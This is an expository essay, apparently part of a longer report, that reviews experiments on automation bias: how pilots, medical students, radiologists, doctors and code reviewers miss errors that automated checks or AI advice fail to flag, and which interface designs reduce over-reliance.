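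People may also watch automation less closely because they have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers monitor an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. The volunteers often missed the automation's failures, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. They also did much better when the automation's reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. A steady record of good results is desirable in a set of checks, but it seems to make people less watchful.

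Uninterrupted time may help an approver who is doing three jobs. But it has no obvious effect on someone who reads the evidence without taking it in, and neither does moving the failures to the top of the page.

### The cost of checking

Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so divided attention cannot fully explain it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. Where they found automation bias in single tasks, people were typically making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a display, and verifying the aid was complicated. They suggest that people defer more when checking takes more mental work. This is plausible and would apply to most sign-offs, where the approver might have to read thousands of lines to confirm one ticked item.

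The evidence that complexity increases automation bias is mixed. Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group, and the reviewers had to rate the complexity of each task themselves. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), from the same research group, found in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that giving medical students longer and more complicated cases made no difference to automation bias. Skitka's students also relied on the aid when checking took only a glance, although that meant looking away from the target.

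*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explaining the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. It did not help much when the maze was easy to check without an explanation, or when the explanation itself took a lot of effort to follow. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The participants seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they stood to gain, which is more encouraging than if they had deferred to the AI regardless of the circumstances.

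### Explanations and forced thinking

Many explanations don't make an answer easier to check. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but they did no better with explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

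The maze results suggest that an explanation helps when the reader can use it to check the AI's answer. A reader can follow a highlighted path through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighted words in a product review show what the AI responded to, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI was right. By this standard, "permissions reviewed, no issues found, because all roles follow the standard template" is a poor explanation for a sign-off page. A list of who can open a customer's file is much better, because an approver can check it against who should have access.

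Other evidence also gives little reason to expect explanations in general to help much. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found no reliable benefit from explanations. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues with a redesigned display is consistent with these findings.

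Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see the machine's answer, or before they can use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants, who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. One design asked for the participant's own decision before revealing the AI's. Another made participants wait, and the last showed the AI's suggestion only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it.

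Participants disliked being made to think and gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its approval screen by a satisfaction survey would tend to pick a less effective one. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though the latter presumably need the help. An approver who must record a judgment fifty times a day may also learn to type something perfunctory, but a single session with online participants can't show whether that happens.

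### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Explanations accompany advice a person has received, but the problem for an approver looking at a page of passes is often that a check failed to raise an alarm. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the response to a warning compliance and trust in the absence of one reliance. His example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburetor. Compliance is acting when the light comes on, and reliance is assuming that there's no ice when it stays off.

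A pilot's response when the light comes on should depend on how often it comes on for nothing, while the response when it stays off should depend on how often it fails to detect ice. The same is true of software checks. In the earlier example, where 5% of releases are defective and the risk after a pass is 1.1%, about 46% of warnings are genuine. If the checks become oversensitive and pass only 80% of sound releases instead of 95%, the share of genuine warnings falls to 17%, but the risk after a pass rises only slightly, to 1.3%. If their miss rate instead doubles from 20% to 40%, the risk after a pass roughly doubles, to 2.2%, while 39% of warnings are still genuine.

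*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) found that an aid prone to misses mainly affected reliance, as the theory predicts, but an aid prone to false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Users of the second aid responded less to its alarms and trusted its silence less, and their overall performance suffered more than with the aid that missed things. A team that makes its checks oversensitive to be safe may therefore get less benefit from them than expected from the arithmetic.

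People also find it hard to ignore uninformative warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students did a visual detection task aided by a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative it was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the display combined the warning with the evidence they were judging. A colored status icon in the middle of the evidence could well have the same effect, which is a reason to leave out indicators known to be uninformative.

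### When problems are rare

Most items that reach an approver are sound, and this alone makes the unsound ones harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures without an automated aid. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

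Part of the effect might come from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back an answer they had just given, and the extra misses largely disappeared. People had apparently got so used to pressing "no" that they pressed it before they finished looking. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* that the problem persisted in harder searches, including one that resembled baggage screening, so adding an "undo" button may not be enough.

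Good automated checks make the problem worse because they remove most defects before a person sees anything. The defects left for the approver to find are rarer and probably subtler, and the summary she reads is mostly good news. Planting known faults in the queue would make faults less rare. Wolfe's percentages should not be applied directly to release approval, because reading a summary is not much like searching a picture, and an approver has more time and can ask questions.

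### Students and professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers with minutes of training and little at stake, but professionals make similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Wolfe and colleagues later found, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), that trained screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

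The simulations are good evidence about what causes these errors. Skitka and her colleagues gave two groups the same events and changed only whether they had an aid, which is nearly impossible to arrange with real approvals. The simulations are much weaker evidence about how often professionals make these errors. A gauge in the cockpit experiment returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed, whereas an approver can usually postpone a decision. Professionals also know their systems well enough to question some results that a student would accept.

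Other differences could make an approver miss more than the students did. The aid in the cockpit experiment failed to announce six events in a hundred over about an hour of flying, so the students had repeated chances to learn that it was fallible. An approver may see hundreds of correct summaries before a bad one arrives, and she may have a manager waiting for the release. The 41% miss rate could therefore be too high or too low for her.

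## Trials with clinicians

Prescribing a medicine or reading an X-ray is closer to a real sign-off than flying a simulated aircraft is, because a trained person has to judge one particular case. In several trials, medical students and doctors did such work with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Nearly all of these trials used invented patients or old images, so mistakes in them harmed nobody.

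### Prescribing with faulty alerts

The 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is probably the most useful of these trials for thinking about approvals, because it compared a working aid, a faulty aid and no aid. Each of 120 students in the last two years of an Australian medical degree worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case listed medicines to prescribe, exactly one of which was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

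In three of the cases, the system raised an alert about the unsafe medicine. In another three, it had no alerts, and the researchers told the students this and advised them to look medicines up. In the remaining three, the system was faulty. It failed to raise an alert about the unsafe medicine and raised a false one about a safe medicine. Students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen at any time. The instructions warned that alerts were occasionally wrong and told students to always double-check.

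Students missed the unsafe medicine 49.1% of the time with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% with the faulty system. They also followed most of the false alerts, leaving out a safe medicine the patient needed in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% with no alerts.

The 77.8% is harder to interpret because whenever the faulty system missed the real error, it also raised a false alert. The false alert may have distracted students from the rest of the list. Since every case contained exactly one error, some students may also have noticed the pattern, assumed the alert had found the error, and stopped looking. The system never missed an error without also raising a false alert, so the figure may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone. But real alert systems also raise many false alarms, so the combination is plausible.

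When the students worked without alerts, they knew that nothing had checked the prescription, but when the faulty system was silent, they could easily assume that it had checked the medicine and found it safe. The experiment was not designed to test wording, but its results fit the idea that people search harder when a summary says "not checked" than when it leaves a blank.

In a third of the cases, the software interrupted students to make them calculate a dose. The interruptions made no detectable difference to how many errors of each kind they made, perhaps partly because the half-finished order was still on the screen when they returned to it.

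### When a fallible alert system is worth having

These rates allow a rough calculation of how good an alert system must be to reduce the total number of missed errors. Suppose it catches a share c of them. If students miss 8.3% of the errors it catches and 77.8% of the others, the share they miss overall is 0.083c + 0.778(1 − c). The system breaks even when this equals the 49.1% that students miss without alerts:

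0.083c + 0.778(1 − c) = 0.491

Solving for c gives 0.287/0.695, or about 41%. A system that catches more than about 41% of errors therefore lowers the total, and one that catches 90% lowers it from 49.1% to 15.3%. But with the second system, about half of the errors that still get through are from the 10% it missed.

A hospital that treated the prescriber as an independent second check would underestimate how many errors get past both the system and the prescriber. It would multiply the system's 10% miss rate by the students' 49.1% and get 4.9%, but with the 77.8% rate the result is 7.8%.

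Some widely used systems fall below the 41% break-even point. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning model used by hundreds of American hospitals. The model detected 33% of cases. If the students' rates applied, a system that caught 33% of errors would raise the share missed from 49% to 55%. This is only an illustration, because detecting sepsis differs from detecting prescribing errors, but it shows that wide adoption doesn't guarantee that a check is above the break-even point.

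The calculation assumes that people rely on the system equally however good it is. They probably rely more on a better one, as the experiments with steadily reliable engine displays suggest. But even if students missed every error that the system missed, the break-even point would rise only to about 56%.

It matters more whether the errors the system catches are as hard for people to find as the ones it misses. Lyell and colleagues made them equally hard, on average, by randomly assigning cases to the working and faulty systems. A real system may catch mostly textbook errors that a doctor would notice anyway. If students working alone missed only 20% of the errors that trigger an alert, each alert would prevent far fewer misses, and the break-even point would be about 71%.

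The equation also omits the harm from false alerts and weights all missed errors equally. If a system catches 90% of errors, the ones it misses would have to be about 13 times as harmful as the ones it catches for the system to do more harm than good. If it catches 60%, they would have to be only about twice as harmful.

As in the simulated cockpit, then, an automated check can reduce errors overall while making people worse at finding the errors it misses.

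### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Radiologists had shown a similar pattern more than a decade earlier, with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A British trial of one such tool had found no significant effect on readers' average performance. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the tool failed. Half of the study's 60 cases were cancers, and the tool had placed no marks on nine of these. Twenty readers who saw the tool's output recalled these nine patients for further tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for 19 other readers who saw the same mammograms without it.

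The researchers originally planned only the first group. When its scores were surprisingly low, they recruited the second to find out whether the cases were just very difficult. They therefore could not assign readers to the groups at random, so differences between the readers could explain some of the gap. Difficulty does partly explain the low scores, since six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six are excluded, readers with the tool recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

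The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked mammogram. The tool marked most normal mammograms too, so its marks often distracted readers, but the absence of a mark was fairly informative. In the image sets from the earlier trial, which the readers had seen, at most one in four unmarked cases was a cancer. In the new set the proportion was one in three, and nobody had told the readers. Ten readers later filled in a questionnaire comparing the two sets. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

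Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader might search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or might notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the computer had not marked it. The tool's designers intended it only to draw attention to areas worth examining, so a reader who treats an unmarked image as evidence that a patient is healthy is using the tool beyond its purpose. An approver does something similar if she takes a security scanner's lack of warnings as evidence that a flaw is absent when the scanner was never meant to check for it.

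The problem persists with today's AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme interpreted 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had already seen the images, which should have made the cancers easier to find, so the order of the sessions can't readily explain the fall.

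Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second when they read images of these cancers with AI, and 0.47 without it. This difference is small compared with the drop in detection. Readers could have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them, but the rate does not show where they looked.

With AI, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases that it wrongly flagged, compared with 21% without AI. False alerts had the opposite effect on the medical students. One case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) suggests a possible reason. The AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, which helped here but would not help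 if the patient had cancer.

These test sets contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does, and AI support has done well in practice. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading without AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. The trial is much better evidence than the test sets on whether to use AI in screening, but it does not show how radiologists dealt with the cancers that the AI missed.

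The comparison with unaided people could also change if those people lose practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures done without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months might explain the fall, and no other study in the review tested directly for a loss of skill. If the effect is real, an approver who has relied on automated checks for years may do worse without them than she would have at the start.

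### X-rays labeled "normal"

Many summaries state outright that an image is fine, instead of leaving the reader to infer it from a missing mark. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested such statements on chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 images in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each image came with the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. One of the researchers had actually chosen the labels and deliberately made 12 wrong, including four cancers labeled normal.

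The radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time without AI. They missed them 33.0% of the time when they saw the false label and believed that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and 26.7% when they believed it would be deleted. In the last session, they again believed that the result would be kept, but a box outlined the suspicious area on every image labeled abnormal, and they missed the cancers 20.7% of the time.

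The boxes helped, which is odd because the four images with cancers labeled normal had no boxes and looked exactly as they had before. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left more attention for the others. If so, a summary that makes reported failures quicker to deal with could also help approvers find what the checks missed. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen every image three times, so they may just have become better at reading these four.

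Radiologists may have been more reluctant to disagree with the AI when they believed its result would be kept on file. When the AI wrongly labeled a healthy patient's image as abnormal, they asked for an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time if they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would be deleted, compared with 51.4% without AI. They also missed more cancers when they thought the result would be kept (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference could be chance. The researchers assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels safer in case of a lawsuit. No participant faced a real lawsuit, so the pressure could be stronger in a hospital. An approver may feel similar pressure not to overrule a "pass" if both the pass and her refusal would be kept on file. Deleting the automated result is hardly a general solution, though, because investigators need to know what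 the approver saw.

The study is very small. The researchers analyzed 20 readings per session, from five radiologists who each read four images. They excluded a sixth radiologist who suspected that the experiment was about his or her own behavior. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.4% to 16.0% without AI, and from 21.5% to 46.9% with the false label and the result kept.

The researchers also only partly balanced the order of the sessions. Three radiologists did the "kept" session before the "deleted" one and two did the reverse, but all five began without AI and finished with the boxes. This weakens the evidence for the boxes much more than the evidence that false labels cause misses, because repeated viewing should have reduced misses after the first session, but they increased.

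The table compares how often people missed a problem without an aid and when the aid failed to flag it.

| Study | Problem | Missed without an aid | Missed when the aid failed to flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 77.8% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Breast cancer, no marks | 54% | 79% |
| Taib and colleagues | Breast cancer missed by AI | 29% (median) | 61% (median) |
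| Bernstein and colleagues | Lung cancer labeled "normal", result kept | 2.7% | 33.0% |

The increases are all between 25 and 32 percentage points. The similarity is probably partly a coincidence, since the tasks differ and the researchers chose cases on which the aid failed. But the increase appears with both students and specialists, and on problems that unaided people usually miss as well as ones they rarely miss.

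### Wrong suggestions and experienced doctors

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

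Even the very experienced group therefore got more than half of these cases wrong. However, according to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these ratings with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than a hospital would tolerate, although it gave the radiologists more chances to notice that the system was unreliable.

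Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. In the trust game described earlier, only the advice labeled "AI" had a significant effect. Replacing the machine's name on a summary with a colleague's may therefore do little to protect a doctor who can't easily tell whether the advice is right.

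Doctors trained in the use of AI are also susceptible to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

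Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the diagnosis and the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

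The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. In three cases, one group of doctors received flawed recommendations while the other received good ones. Because there was also no group without AI, the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Another trial that Sánchez reviews gives a hint about which effect was larger. Fifty doctors scored about the same with access to GPT-4 as without it, 76% against 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. If good advice adds so little, most of the difference in the Pakistani trial would have to come from doctors being misled. This is a guess, because the two trials used different models and cases. The 50-doctor trial also shows that doctors can fail to benefit from an aid that is better than they are, and a warning about over-reliance might make that problem worse.

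### A traffic light beside the advice

Dratsch has suggested reducing automation bias by showing the probability of each AI output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Qazi's group tested something similar in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026). In that trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the doctors could see the same recommendations, but one group also saw signals about how far to trust them.

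The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a colored light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the color depended on the average of three AI models' confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. A standard safety warning remained even beside a green light.

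Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, particularly because the signals require no extra work from doctors. But the interval is wide, and a benefit of one or two points would be much less interesting than one of ten.

The trial also cannot show which signal was responsible, because one group of doctors saw every signal and the other saw none. The general accuracy figure might have made doctors more skeptical of every recommendation. Or doctors might have used the light to decide which recommendations to question, in which case the general figure could be useless. The two might also work only together, since a doctor may need the reminder that ChatGPT is fallible to take a red light seriously. A trial with four groups (neither signal, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, and both) could distinguish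 these possibilities, but it would need more participants to be as precise.

It would be useful to know, because the light takes much more work to produce than the accuracy figure. Anyone can print a figure at the top of a page, but the light requires further AI models to assess every case. That makes it another automated check, with its own miss rate. One of the three models, GPT-5.1, was from the same family as the system whose advice they were rating, so it may miss some of the same errors. The overall score does not show what doctors did when a wrong recommendation had a green or orange light. The mammography trials give some reason to worry about those cases.

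The score also does not show whether the signals reduced automation bias. They gave doctors new information, in effect a second opinion from several models, and people may do better with more information even if they are no more critical of it. The equivalent for an approver would be a page where separate tools rate how far to trust each passed check. This might well help, but the designers would need to measure how often approvers accept a defect that all of the tools have rated as safe.

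### Explaining a diagnosis

A summary can also include the reasoning behind a verdict. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats for AI advice with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

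The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five did not clearly improve accuracy over having no AI. Radiologists nevertheless found the formats about equally helpful.

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step argument made it easier to tell good advice from bad. Their figures support this compared with the list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step argument 30.4% of the time. They followed the bare diagnosis 25.0% of the time if the brief text that came with it was correct and 30.6% if it was not, so the argument did not make them noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers than the bare diagnosis did. With the list, they adopted a wrong first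 diagnosis 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct.

The formats also changed the advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step, in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis, and in 13 when it gave a list and only the first item counted. One extra correct case raises AI accuracy by 5 percentage points, so better advice could account for a good part of the step-by-step format's 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis. The rates for following wrong advice therefore come from four, five and seven cases respectively, which were not all the same cases.

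The researchers first tried to correct for this with a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step argument still had an advantage. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats. In those cases, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. This restriction also removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered, so the result does not rule out a real benefit.

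The trial is a reasonable basis for testing a step-by-step argument on an approval page, but it is weak evidence that the argument would help approvers catch a wrong verdict. As with the mazes, any benefit would probably depend on whether the approver could verify the steps.

The poor results with the list are more surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people take five named options for a complete set, so they are less likely to think of others. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a sign-off page that lists five risks and marks each as checked could make an approver less likely to think of other risks.

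## Experiments with code reviewers and approvers of AI agents

A list of bugs might keep a programmer from looking for others, just as a list of five diagnoses may keep a doctor from thinking of a sixth. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) studied this with 29 professional developers, who reviewed short programs containing planted faults. For some programs, they had an AI model's review to start from.

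### Starting from an AI's review

The programs included a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, and the longest had 528 lines. About 70% of the 48 planted faults made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave wrongly. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions: working alone, starting from a review by GPT-4, and starting from a review that named every planted fault.

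GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review reported a median of 50% of the faults, the same as developers who worked alone. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from GPT-4's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a fault, but the estimate is so uncertain that the review could have halved or doubled those odds.

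Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and their reviews listed an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone. But the extra issues were mostly minor, and GPT-4 missed some serious faults, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

GPT-4's review also seems to have narrowed where developers looked. Developers who were given one added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 that developers found alone. Some drop was inevitable, because GPT-4 had already listed issues they would have found. But the reviews that started from GPT-4's also commented on fewer different lines of code, 371 compared with 484 for reviews written alone. If a team requires two signatures and both reviewers start from the same AI review, they will tend to concentrate on the same lines, and the second signature will add less.

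Reviews took a median of 42 minutes with GPT-4's help and 37 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 code changes in which automated comments also did not speed up reviews. The developers in Tufano's study rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 with GPT-4's review and 3.5 without it. The AI's review changed where they looked without making them much more confident in the result, so a team that asked its reviewers only about their confidence would not have noticed the change.

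The review that named every planted fault simulated a future tool. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it. Developers kept nearly all of its comments and so usually reported every fault. They took a median of 50 minutes, which suggests that they checked the comments instead of just copying them. But because the review was complete, this condition didn't test what happens when a very good tool leaves out one serious fault. The prescribing and X-ray trials suggest that people would often miss it.

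Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the human has finished. Their experiment didn't test this. They inferred it from the narrowed search, though it fits the experiments in which people did better if they had to decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives another reason to keep the reviews separate. ChatGPT reviewed 179 real code changes and raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. When two reviewers find such different things, letting both finish their own search is worthwhile, even though it saves no time.

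### What stronger models change

GPT-4's 42% is badly out of date. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs in a benchmark, whether the prompt asked for just a verdict or also for an explanation and a fix. When asked for an explanation and a fix, they also rejected 16% of the correct programs.

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 programs were buggy, the AI would reject about 99 of them and 144 of the 900 sound ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms. Developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) worried that false alarms would distract them from real issues. Of the 757 programs the AI accepted, about one would be buggy. The experiments on rare targets suggest that a human reviewer who reads hundreds of sound programs in a row would have trouble noticing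 it.

When the AI rejects a program, its explanation and proposed fix give the reviewer something to test, but they don't help when the AI accepts a program with a bug. AI judges found that the explanation identified the planted bug in nearly every correct rejection. The rates come from benchmark programs, but changes to a large working system are probably harder to review.

It would be useful to repeat Tufano's experiment with a model this good. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias in the review of AI-written code as a subject for future controlled studies. The newer experiments mostly measure time and attention. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI tool turned reviewers' comments into proposed patches. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because the reviewers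 felt responsible for checking them. Meta then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen and left them visible to the code's author, and the slowdown disappeared. Meta considered this result safe, but it measured safety by review time. If reviewers had been using the extra time to catch bad patches, the new layout would have removed that protection too.

To test whether labeling code as AI-generated makes reviewers more careful, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) attributed pieces of human-written code to a fictional AI tool and tracked reviewers' eye movements. Reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but did not scrutinize it more closely.

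### Order, comments and checklists

Popular review tools list changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order matters. In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and about half of the participants saw those two files swapped.

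One bug denied customers a discount they should have received. When its file came first, 61% of participants found it, compared with 36% when it came last. For the other bug, which overcharged for deliveries to Britain, the difference was smaller (52% against 43%) and could be due to chance. The pattern is clearer across both bugs together. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file. Participants also kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Yet more than 70% said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

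The order of areas on a sign-off page is easy to change. In the invented release, an alphabetical list would put "permissions" well below "animations" and "buttons". Approvers will probably pay less attention to whatever comes last, so it seems better to order the areas by how much harm a defect could do than by how many checks failed.

Comments can also steer reviewers. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a colleague's comment about one bug would draw reviewers toward similar bugs and away from others. Some of the 85 developers saw such a comment before they started, while the rest saw the same code without it. In one version, the comment warned that the code could crash if it received a missing value. Reviewers rarely look for this because they expect other parts of the program to prevent it. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found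 a second bug of the same kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. A comment about a more familiar kind of bug made no clear difference.

Spadini and colleagues found no significant evidence that comments distracted reviewers from other kinds of bug, and saw no reason to hide the comments. Their evidence on distraction is much weaker than their evidence that a comment can remind reviewers what to look for. Across the two versions, 63% of developers who saw a comment found the bug of a different kind, compared with 71% who did not see one. The sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of nearly 30 percentage points to a rise of about 10.

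A single comment about a neglected kind of bug helped people find more, while GPT-4's full review seemed to narrow their search. This may be because the comment gave readers something new to look for, whereas a full review can make them think the search is finished, although the experiments differ in many other ways.

Some of Spadini's participants missed a bug because they assumed the tests covered such cases, though they could have scrolled down the page and checked the test code. There was no claim on the page that the tests covered everything, so the mere presence of automated checks falsely reassured them.

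Checklists are a more systematic kind of reminder. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared unguided review with a plain checklist and with a guided one, in which software led the reviewer through the steps. Seventy developers each did three reviews. Those with the guided checklist found more defects in a small change, while those with the plain checklist did better on one of the large changes. Wurzel Gonçalves told the magazine Horizons that the guided version does not help with complex tasks because it limits the reviewer's own approach. This is plausible, but the results are too inconsistent to establish it. Most participants were new to code review, and they found few defects whichever method they used.

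The researchers had hoped that checklists would help by reducing mental effort. Instead, participants who reported more effort tended to do better.

### Checking an agent's finished work

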